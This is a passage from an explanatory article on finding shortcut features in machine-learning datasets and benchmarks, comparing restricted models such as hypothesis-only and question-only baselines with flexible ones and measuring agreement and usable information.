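# Finding dataset shortcuts with a set of different models, and what the method can prove

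## What is a shortcut in a dataset, and why can one model's score not reveal it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts a dataset's labels but is not what the dataset's designers wanted to test. Shortcuts are most harmful in benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to measure whether a model has some ability, such as recognising objects or following an argument, because a model can use a shortcut to score well without having the ability at all. One way to look for shortcuts is to run several models that differ in the information they can use and in what they learn most easily, and compare which models succeed on which items.

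A dataset of this kind pairs each item, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. Researchers usually split the items at random into training data and test data. During training, the model adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels. It then labels the test data, which it has not seen before, without further adjustment. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source, and a regularity in one will almost certainly appear in the other. Statisticians call such test data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". The model's score is meaningful only when compared with chance level, the score that guessing would produce, which is 50% with two equally common labels and 33.3% with three.

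### Cows on grass

Suppose a test set holds 500 photographs labeled "cow" and 500 labeled "camel". Photographers mostly find cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so 475 of the cows stand on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. The other 25 cows are on sand, and the other 25 camels are on grass. The animal's body is the intended feature, meaning the property of the input that the designers want a model to use. The background is a shortcut. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 950 photographs right, or 95%.

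Those numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real systems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside cow, the closest label was "mammal". The paper's experiment with camera traps, fixed cameras that passing animals trigger, is more useful evidence than three photographs. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those sites and on images from sites it had never seen. It misnamed the animal in 19.06% of images from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these figures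 to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at the new sites was still more than double that at the familiar ones. Background is therefore probably only part of the explanation, since lighting and camera type also change from site to site.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered cases like these from vision, language and robotics and argued that they were one phenomenon. Their paper gave the field much of its vocabulary. They mostly use "shortcut" for the decision rule a model learns, and "shortcut opportunity" for the feature in the data that makes the rule work. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain a shortcut opportunity that no model has used yet.

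### A shortcut for whom?

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. If the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, the water behind them is a shortcut. If the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's body is the shortcut. The pixels, labels and correlations are the same in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals from a metal token on the X-ray, and did reasonably well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate. If the task were to sort the X-rays by hospital, the token would be the relevant feature.

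Therefore, no statistic computed from the data alone can separate shortcuts from intended features. Somebody has to say what the dataset is for. More data will not solve this problem either. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that the collection process creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the signature, but a larger and more representative sample of the world's cows will contain more grass, because cows do live on grass.

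Researchers have tried to define shortcuts in ways that depend less on anyone's intentions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how 287 papers used the term "spurious" correlation. In 126 of them (44%), it meant a correlation that fails to hold on other data, and in 104 (36%), one that is irrelevant to the task. Only 12 papers (4%) used the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. A paper could fit more than one category.

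Failure under changed conditions is the most popular criterion for a shortcut because it is the easiest to test, for example by showing a cow classifier photos of cows on a beach. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, make the criterion more precise using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They call a feature a shortcut if at least one of the paths connecting it to the label in the training setting does not carry over to the setting where people will use the model. A hospital's watermark on a chest X-ray, for instance, may predict COVID-19 in the four hospitals that supplied the data and predict nothing in a fifth. Bellamy and colleagues accept that whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the list of settings, so a model used only in the first four hospitals may have no shortcut.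 *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same undesirable cues can also appear in outside test data, in which case a model that relies on them still passes the changed-conditions test.

Causal irrelevance works less well as a definition of a shortcut, though it sounds more principled. In Bellamy and colleagues' graph, COVID-19 causes opacity in the lungs, which radiologists look for. It also affects which hospital admits the patient, and so which watermark ends up on the image. Both features are effects of the disease, so causation alone cannot distinguish the legitimate feature from the shortcut. A stricter rule that admits only causes of the label would also exclude the opacity. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested such a restriction on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as diagnosing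 diabetes from survey answers. In every task, models using all the features were more accurate than models limited to the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. Their simulations suggest that models limited to causal features would be more accurate if the domains differed strongly enough, but a feature can still predict the label in a new domain without causing it.

A third family of definitions is based on ease of learning. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, and define a shortcut as the feature that is easier to extract but less reliable. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, require a shortcut to be both easy to learn and misleading. These definitions help explain why models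 rely on shortcuts, but they also make the shortcut depend on the model, since what is easy for one network may be hard for another. They can also miss shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) examined bird photographs containing two shortcuts, and a measure based on ease of learning could not detect the one the network learned later.

The definition by purpose seems the right starting point for judging a benchmark, because a benchmark comes with a claim about what it measures and often has no deployment setting. The other definitions are better understood as sources of evidence about whether that claim holds.

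### What reading the items misses

Many shortcuts are hard to find by looking through a dataset, because they exist only as regularities across the whole dataset and nothing in a single item marks them as important. Others are easier to see. Anyone who looks through a few hundred pictures of cows, for example, will notice the grass.

A study led by Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Nobody believes that a knee holds this information, but the networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Presumably something like the X-ray equipment varied with the patients' habits. A radiologist could study any one of the images closely and find nothing wrong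 with it.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, measured how much of this hidden regularity ordinary photographs carry. They mixed images from three large web collections and trained networks to identify which collection each came from. The best network reached 84.7% on new images, against a chance level of 33.3%, although the paper describes the task as challenging for people. A network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He replaced the collections with random samples from a single one, and the task soon became impossible, so the networks in the main experiment must have found real differences. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) questions whether high accuracy in such experiments shows any meaningful difference in the content of the pictures. That doubt is fair, but a model can use a difference as a shortcut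 whether or not it is meaningful.

Such traces become a problem when an item's source correlates with its label. This happened with some of the COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had taken the positive X-rays from one dataset and the negative ones from another. Any mark of origin, however faint, then indicated the diagnosis.

Tools that explain a model's answer on one image don't reliably reveal shortcuts either. *Mask of Truth* applied such a tool, which highlights the regions that contributed to an answer, to models that detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The tool highlighted pacemakers, which a doctor can recognise at once as a plausible shortcut, but also spots near the edge of the image for no apparent reason. The paper notes that explanations of single images may fail to detect a global shortcut such as scanner noise.

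### Two models with the same score

A shortcut that people cannot see will not show up in a model's score either, because the score measures only how often the model was right. In the cow example, the rule based on the ground scores 95%. A model that recognises the animals but misclassifies the one photograph in twenty that is blurry also scores 95%. The two fail on different photographs, but the score does not show which ones.

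When the shortcut agrees with the label on every item, even a model's individual answers can't reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset of stars and moons to illustrate this. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, moons in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: go by shape, count white pixels, or go by location. All three give the same answers on test data from the same source. A simple network trained on these images did very well until the researchers moved the shapes around, when it dropped to random guessing because it had learned location.

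In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) ran a version with measured scores. They made each image from two small pictures, one above the other. The bottom picture, a coat or a dress, was the intended feature, and the top picture was a planted shortcut that matched the label perfectly. In one dataset the top picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder for the network to learn than the clothing. In the other it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier. They trained the same type of network on each dataset and then blanked out the top half of the images.

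| Planted shortcut | Score on same-source data | Score with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (harder than the clothing) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (easier than the clothing) | 99.95% | 50.75% |

The network that had learned almost nothing about clothes scored higher on the ordinary test. Murali and colleagues could detect its reliance on the shortcut because they had added the shortcut themselves and knew which half of each image to blank out.

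When several rules fit the data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another, including its architecture, training objective, earlier training and the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. Many neural networks tend to use the easiest feature that works, which researchers call simplicity bias. A high score shows that the model found some solution, but doesn't show which one.

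### Too many candidates to test one by one

An auditor might set out to do what Murali and colleagues did, which is to list every feature that could be a shortcut and check how well each one predicts the labels. With k yes-or-no features, that takes k checks, and it would catch the grass but miss the stars and moons. If each shape appears equally often in its two corners, knowing only whether it is in the top half, or only whether it is in the left half, doesn't help predict the label, but the two facts together determine it.

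So the auditor has to test combinations of features. Each feature is either in a combination or out of it, so k features give 2ᵏ combinations, including the empty one. Ten features give 1,024, which is manageable. Twenty give 1,048,576, which would take two years to test at one minute each. Thirty features, which is few for a photograph, give more than a billion combinations and would take about two thousand years.

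The arithmetic also makes the procedure look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody can list the possible shortcuts. Bellamy and colleagues mention that scanners from different manufacturers leave a signature in chest X-rays that people cannot see. No one would have listed that signature before a model had detected it.

Training a model searches for whatever predicts the labels, without needing a list of features to check. But each model finds only the solution its inductive bias favours, which is a reason to use models with different biases. Murali and colleagues give an example in which models sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and a white patch sits in the bottom left corner of every even digit and the bottom right corner of every odd one. A standard fully connected network learned the position of the patch and did badly once the patch moved at random. A second network,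 called Deep Sets, processes each piece of the image separately and then pools the results, so position doesn't affect its output and the patch didn't harm its performance. When two such models disagree, the disagreement is a clue to the feature that only one of them uses. The clue is stronger when a model has no access to the intended feature but still performs better than chance.

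## How does a set of models expose a shortcut?

The most useful model for finding a shortcut is a restricted model, which by design cannot see or cannot compute the intended feature. If it still predicts the labels better than chance, it must be using something else. Researchers compare the results of restricted models with those of flexible models, which could in principle use both the intended feature and any shortcut. Together these models form a model set.

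The simplest restricted model is a partial-input baseline, which receives only part of each item, such as the answer options without the question. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives the usual method, which is to choose a part of the input, remove everything else from the training and test items, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. The procedure for a set of models has seven steps.

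1. State the intended feature.
2. Choose restricted models that have no access to it and flexible models that do.
3. Train every model on the same items and test it on the same held-out items.
4. Compare each score with chance.
5. Make a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, and mark every answer right or wrong.
6. Look at the shared successes, meaning the items that several different models get right, and at the items that separate the models.
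7. Remove or balance the suspected shortcut, retrain, and see which scores fall.

### An invented dataset of leaves

Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs of leaves, 500 from oaks and 500 from maples, and want to test whether a model can tell the two apart by their outlines. The dataset and its results are invented.

Which models count as restricted depends on how the intended feature is worded. If the purpose were only to tell oaks from maples, autumn colour would be a fair clue, and a model that could detect only colour would not count as restricted. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tests visual perception with an unusually precise intended feature. It uses topological properties, which depend on the whole image and stay the same when local features change. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao have also worked on a related method called shortcut hull learning.

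For the leaves, the researchers choose four models. The colour-only model receives the proportion of each colour in the photograph, with no positions. The patch model receives the photograph in black and white, divided into small squares, and averages the scores it gives to each square separately. The squares must be too small to show the pointed tip of a maple leaf, because otherwise they would include part of the outline and the model's success would mean little. If they were in colour, the patch model could use the same shortcut as the colour-only model, and its score would add no information. The two flexible models are a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring regions of an image into larger and larger ones, and a transformer, which can relate any part of the image to any other from the start.

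A thousand images are too few to set many aside for testing, so the researchers use cross-validation. They divide the images into five groups of 200, train on four groups, score the fifth, and rotate until every image has a score from a model that did not train on it. All four leaf models use the same five groups. Two photographs of the same leaf must go into the same group, or even the colour-only model could recognise the leaf from the other photograph. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-validation to look for shortcuts in benchmarks that combine text with images or video.

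The colour-only model gets 700 images right (70%), the patch model 510 (51%), the convolutional network 900 (90%) and the transformer 800 (80%). A model that guessed would get 500 right on average, and between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The patch model's score is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while the colour-only model's score is far above that range.

Chance is a less useful baseline for a model that has already learned a lot before the audit. A large language model may answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the picture because it was trained on text about refrigerators. Brown and colleagues therefore compare a text-only model with itself before and after training on the benchmark's questions. They tested MMStar, whose makers had tried to keep only questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos.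 Before training, the model assigned the correct option an average probability of 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench. Training raised this by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The larger gain on VSI-Bench suggests that its questions contain regularities that a test without training had not revealed.

### Reading the pattern of scores

| Pattern | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
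| A restricted model beats chance | The dataset contains a shortcut in the part of the input that this model can use | Whether the flexible models use it too |
| Only flexible models beat chance | The restricted models found no shortcut | Whether the flexible models use the intended feature or a shortcut beyond the restricted models' reach |
| All models succeed about equally well | A shortcut alone is enough to explain the scores | Whether any model has the intended ability |
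| All models stay at chance | No model learned anything that predicts the labels | Whether the task is too hard, the training data too few or the labels wrong |

The leaf dataset belongs in the top row. Results in that row are strong evidence for a shortcut because they would be very unlikely without one. If colour had no connection with the labels, the colour-only model would have nothing to learn from and would almost never score 700. The convolutional network could easily score 900 by learning either the outline or a shortcut, so its success hardly changes the odds. Adding the transformer doesn't help much, and neither would adding ten more flexible models, since they might all have learned the outline. They might also all have learned the same shortcut, and how often real models agree for that reason has to be measured.

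This argument works only if the restriction excludes the intended feature. Some researchers instead restrict a model's capacity and give it the whole input. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a detector of this type, a small network meant to pick up the features that are easiest to learn. The approach assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended feature. If the intended feature is also easy, the small network will learn it and raise a false alarm. The network's success is a reason to look further, but it is much weaker evidence than the success of a model that was not given the outline.

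Even a truly restricted model provides evidence about the dataset, not about how other models solve it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) demonstrated this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it undecided. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%, and one that also saw the premise scored 91%. The 70% shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels, but it doesn't show that the second model mostly ignored the premise.

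To test whether a model given both sentences used the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger took SNLI examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, and rewrote 300 premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking an ox in a green field, and the new one had her sitting on an ox in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong every time. The model given both sentences was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the sixth, from undecided to true. It evidently used the premise, though not reliably.

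### Comparing the models image by image

To see whether the leaf models succeed on the same photographs, the researchers count how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs. They leave out the patch model because its accuracy is close to chance.

| | Both flexible models right | Only the convolutional network right | Only the transformer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only model right (700 images) | 660 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
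| Colour-only model wrong (300 images) | 120 | 100 | 10 | 70 |

All three models are right about 660 images. If their successes were independent, the expected number would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 504. The excess is a reason to look at those photographs, but it doesn't establish that all three models use colour. Some leaves are sharper and better lit, and any competent model will tend to get those right. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of the agreement between image-recognition models to such differences in difficulty.

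The 300 images that the colour-only model gets wrong are more helpful. When the researchers look at them, they find only green maple leaves. The other 200 maples are red because they were photographed in autumn, and all the oaks are green, so the colour-only model has learned to answer "maple" for red and "oak" for green. On the green maples, the convolutional network is right 220 times out of 300 (73%). The transformer is right 130 times (43%), which is worse than chance, so it appears to rely heavily on colour.

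Researchers often summarise such comparisons with a single number called error consistency, introduced by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) in *Beyond accuracy*. It measures how much more often two models are both right or both wrong on an item than expected from their accuracies alone. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree most of the time. Two models that each score 95%, for example, must agree on at least 90% of the items even if they never get the same one wrong (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*).

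Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the models' errors were independent, both would be right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the expected agreement is

p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If p_obs is the agreement the researchers actually observe, error consistency is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

This is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two judges, applied to whether each answer is correct. A value of 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same items. Zero means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often.

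The convolutional network is 90% accurate and the transformer is 80% accurate. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. They are both right on 780 images and both wrong on 80, so the observed agreement is 0.86. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46.

That figure is higher than it looks, because kappa could not have exceeded 0.62. The two models differ by 100 correct answers, so they must disagree on at least 100 images. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that unequal accuracies always limit kappa in this way. They show that when the accuracies are equal, kappa is the proportion of answers that one model would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement. They also found that kappa is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval that can still be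 about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and accuracies of around 75%.

The two flexible models differ much less in their agreement with the colour-only model when each kappa is divided by its ceiling. The transformer's kappa is 0.58 out of a possible 0.74 (79%), and the convolutional network's is 0.29 out of a possible 0.41 (71%). The raw kappas alone could therefore overstate how much more the transformer relies on colour. The transformer's poor result on green maples is better evidence of reliance on colour than either kappa.

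Even high error consistency would not show that two models use the same feature. *Beyond accuracy* illustrates this with quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same list.

### Measuring a shortcut in bits

Counting correct answers also makes the colour shortcut look broader than it is. The colour-only model gets all 500 oaks right only because it answers "oak" for anything green. A measure based on the model's probabilities separates these lucky correct answers from the red maples, which can be identified by colour alone.

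Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed such a measure. Usable information, or V-information, is how much a given family of models can learn about the label from the input. V stands for the family, for example every function that a certain network could compute with different parameters. X is the input, Y the label, and f[X](Y) the probability that model f assigns to the correct label after receiving X. The definition needs two quantities:

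H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

The symbol ∅ means a blank input. The quantity −log₂ of a probability is a measure of surprise in bits, which is 0 when the model was certain of the correct label and 1 when it gave that label a probability of one half. Usable information is the reduction in average surprise that the input makes possible:

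I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-usable information by training two models from the same family, one on the real inputs and one on blank inputs, and comparing their surprisal (the negative log probability of the correct label) on held-out items. The method also gives each item its own value, the surprisal without the input minus the surprisal with it.

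For the leaves, a model with a blank input can only assign 50% to each label, so its surprise is always 1 bit. A model given the colour can assign 100% to maple when the leaf is red, so its surprise falls to 0. Of the 800 green leaves, 500 are oaks, so the best prediction for a green leaf is 62.5% oak and 37.5% maple.

- Each of the 200 red maples gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- Each of the 500 green oaks gets 1 − 0.678 = 0.322 bits.
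- Each of the 300 green maples gets 1 − 1.415 = −0.415 bits, because colour points to the wrong answer.

The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.322 − 0.3 × 0.415, or about 0.24 bits out of a possible 1. A model that uses only colour gets 70% of the images right but has less than a quarter of the information needed to determine every label with certainty. A designer should look at the red maples first.

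The usable information depends on the model family as well as the data. In the stars and moons example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. One family of models might only be able to add a score for top or bottom to a score for left or right. Such a model can get three corners right only by being badly wrong about the fourth. If all four corners are equally common, its average surprise can't fall below 1 bit, the same as with a blank input, so the usable information is 0 bits. With the same images and labels, a family that can consider vertical and horizontal position in combination identifies every shape, so the usable information is 1 bit.

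Xu and colleagues give encryption as a more extreme example. Encrypting a message doesn't change its Shannon information, the standard measure, because that measure assumes unlimited computing power, which would be enough to decrypt the text. But the information that an ordinary language model can use drops to almost nothing. The two measures are equal if the family V contains every possible function. Saying that a shortcut contains 0.24 bits is therefore meaningless without naming the family, and a value of zero for one family doesn't rule out a shortcut in the dataset that another family could use.

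*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) presents ten pass-or-fail tests for datasets based on this measure. One of its examples is a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The full text of the tweets held 0.649 bits of usable information for a small language model, and a list of offensive words alone held 0.563. Some of that is legitimate because such words do occur in hate speech, but the designers might still require the rest of the text to add something. Zhang and colleagues report that the dataset passes this test if the threshold is an extra 0.01 bits and fails if it is 0.1. The right threshold depends on what the dataset is for, so the calculation cannot determine it.

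### Removing the suspected shortcut

So far the researchers have observed that colour predicts the labels and that some errors are consistent with models relying on colour. To confirm that the models rely on it, they change the dataset and retrain. Deleting only the 200 red maples would leave 300 maples and 500 oaks, and a model that always answered "oak" would then score 62.5%. They therefore also delete 200 oaks at random, which leaves 600 green leaves, 300 of each kind.

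Training on fewer images lowers scores by itself, so the researchers need a control. They draw another 600 images at random from the original dataset, again half of each kind, keeping the original mix of colours. Brown and colleagues use the same safeguard, comparing every targeted removal with a random removal of equal size. The results below are invented.

| Model | All 1,000 images | Random 600 | Green leaves only (600) |
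|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Small patches only | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Convolutional network | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Transformer | 80% | 76% | 58% |

The colour-only model drops to chance, so the red leaves explain all of its success. The transformer scores 18 points below its control, so most of what it had learned was probably colour. The convolutional network loses only 4 points, so it must be using something that the green leaves still contain. That may well be the outline, but it could also be a shortcut that neither restricted model can detect, such as where the photographer placed each leaf in the frame, since the colour proportions and the averaged patches both discard position.

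The researchers could instead have tested the original networks on black-and-white photographs without retraining them. That would show whether those particular networks rely on colour, whereas retraining shows whether models can learn the task without it. The results of that test would also be harder to interpret, since a network trained only on colour photographs may do badly on black-and-white ones just because they differ from its training data.

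In text datasets, length is often a shortcut, like leaf colour. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, recommends checking whether a detector stays accurate when length no longer predicts the label. It also recommends testing the detector on at least one other dataset without further training.

Balancing one feature can unbalance another. For example, if most of the green maples came from one photographer, deleting the red ones would strengthen the link between that photographer's style and the label. Brown and colleagues therefore rerun their diagnosis after each batch of removals.

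## What have restricted models found in real benchmarks?

Restricted models have beaten chance on many well-known benchmarks, sometimes using very little of the input. How much this counts against a benchmark depends on what the restriction removed. A model that keeps choosing the right answer without seeing the question must be using a shortcut, but one that recognises a flamingo from a small patch of a photograph may be relying on the beak, which is legitimate evidence.

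### Hypotheses without premises

The best-documented case is natural language inference, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each sentence as a collection of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

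The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers received a premise, such as an image caption, and wrote one sentence for each label. Many seem to have worked in the quickest way. To contradict a premise, they added a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of a false hypothesis. To write an undecided hypothesis, they added a cause or purpose that was not in the caption, which tended to make the sentence longer. For a true hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged this, since their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the strongest signs of a true hypothesis. No single word explains the classifier's score, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

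In 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*).

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
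| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SciTail | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% |
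| MPE | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave every item the same label. Crowd-written hypotheses don't fully explain the gains, because the gain on SPR, whose hypotheses were not crowd-written, was about as large as the one on MultiNLI. On SPR, the network even beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that were also given the premise.

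Two of these results need careful interpretation. A typical SPR hypothesis is that the judge was aware of the dismissing, and anyone who knows what judges do would guess this is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that such world knowledge may be a fair part of understanding language, even though it bypasses the premise. In DPR, the premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." The hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, so a model that sees only the hypothesis isn't really restricted. Its score of 50% probably reflects the limits of a 2018 network trained on 3,400 examples, and a current language model might well do better without any shortcut.

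These scores are old, but researchers still use the baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds a hypothesis-only model on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, as part of a method for making full models rely less on such clues.

### Questions without images

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the first large benchmark for this task, already included restricted models. The benchmark's answers were free text, and the models chose from the 1,000 most frequent ones.

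| What the model or person received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "yes") | 29.7% |
| Image only | 28.1% |
| Question only | 50.4% |
| Question and image | 57.8% |
| People, question only | 40.8% |
| People, question and image | 83.3% |

Seeing the image added 7 points to the model's score and more than 42 to people's. The question-only model also did better than people who couldn't see the image, which is hard to explain by common sense alone. The model had learned how answers were distributed in this dataset. For example, "2" was the answer to 26% of the questions that asked for a number, and "yes" was the answer to 59% of the yes-or-no questions.

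*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced the second version of the dataset, which pairs questions with similar images that call for different answers. If a question appears once with each image, a model that ignores the images can get at most one of the two right. This reduced the problem, but *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) still measured 44.1% for a question-only model on the new version. An image-only model scored 23.7%, a reasonable stand-in for chance, since on the first version such a model did about as well as answering "yes" every time.

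Current models can also succeed without the image because of what they learned before the test. Brown and colleagues distinguish shortcuts based on knowledge from those based on a benchmark's own statistics, and found some benchmarks with mostly the first kind and others with mostly the second. MMMU is a set of university-level questions with images. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. But when Brown and colleagues trained a smaller text-only model on part of MMMU and tested it on the rest, its average probability for the correct option barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.6%. There was little to learn from the other questions, so GPT-4o's success probably came from knowledge from its earlier training.

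VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, showed the opposite pattern. Training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7% across all questions, including numerical ones. Always giving the most frequent answer for each question type scores 34.0%. Software generated most of the questions from templates, and the answer to over half of the counting questions was "2". CV-Bench also uses templates, and some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were closer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was closer in none of its 42. The text-only model's score on CV-Bench rose from 47.3% to 60.3%, compared with 41.8% for chance.

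Such regularities can make a model appear to have learned a skill. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, and its score on the benchmark rose from 36.7% to 57.1%. Its score without the video rose nearly as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%. They have since released a smaller version of the benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, on which the trained model's score without the video falls to 32.0%. They did not repeat their diagnosis on the smaller version, and they state that shortcuts remain in it.

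Some recent benchmarks do better on the blind test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) presents 522 visual tasks, and its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted each one three times without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once and only 4 all three times. Flipping a coin on each attempt would pass about one task all three times for every seven passed at least once, or roughly 10 of the 67. Passing 4 is therefore consistent with guessing, though somewhat below the number expected from coin flips. The wording of some questions still helped. One question asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, then invented uprooted trees as evidence. The test involved no training on the benchmark's own questions, so it could miss regularities like those in VSI-Bench.

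A large drop in a model's score without images does not show that every question needs its image. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many subjects, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini scored substantially lower without the images. *KMMMU* also reports a manual review of the 60 questions that GPT-5 Mini still answered correctly, which found that a fair number could be solved from the text.

Comparing blind scores across benchmarks requires a correction for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses the fraction

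(accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance).

Without the images, a small model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so the two benchmarks seemed about equally easy to answer blind. After correction for chance, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. The two BLINK figures imply that even with images the model's accuracy was only about 1.3 times chance, so most of the raw accuracy it kept there came from guessing.

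### Answers without questions

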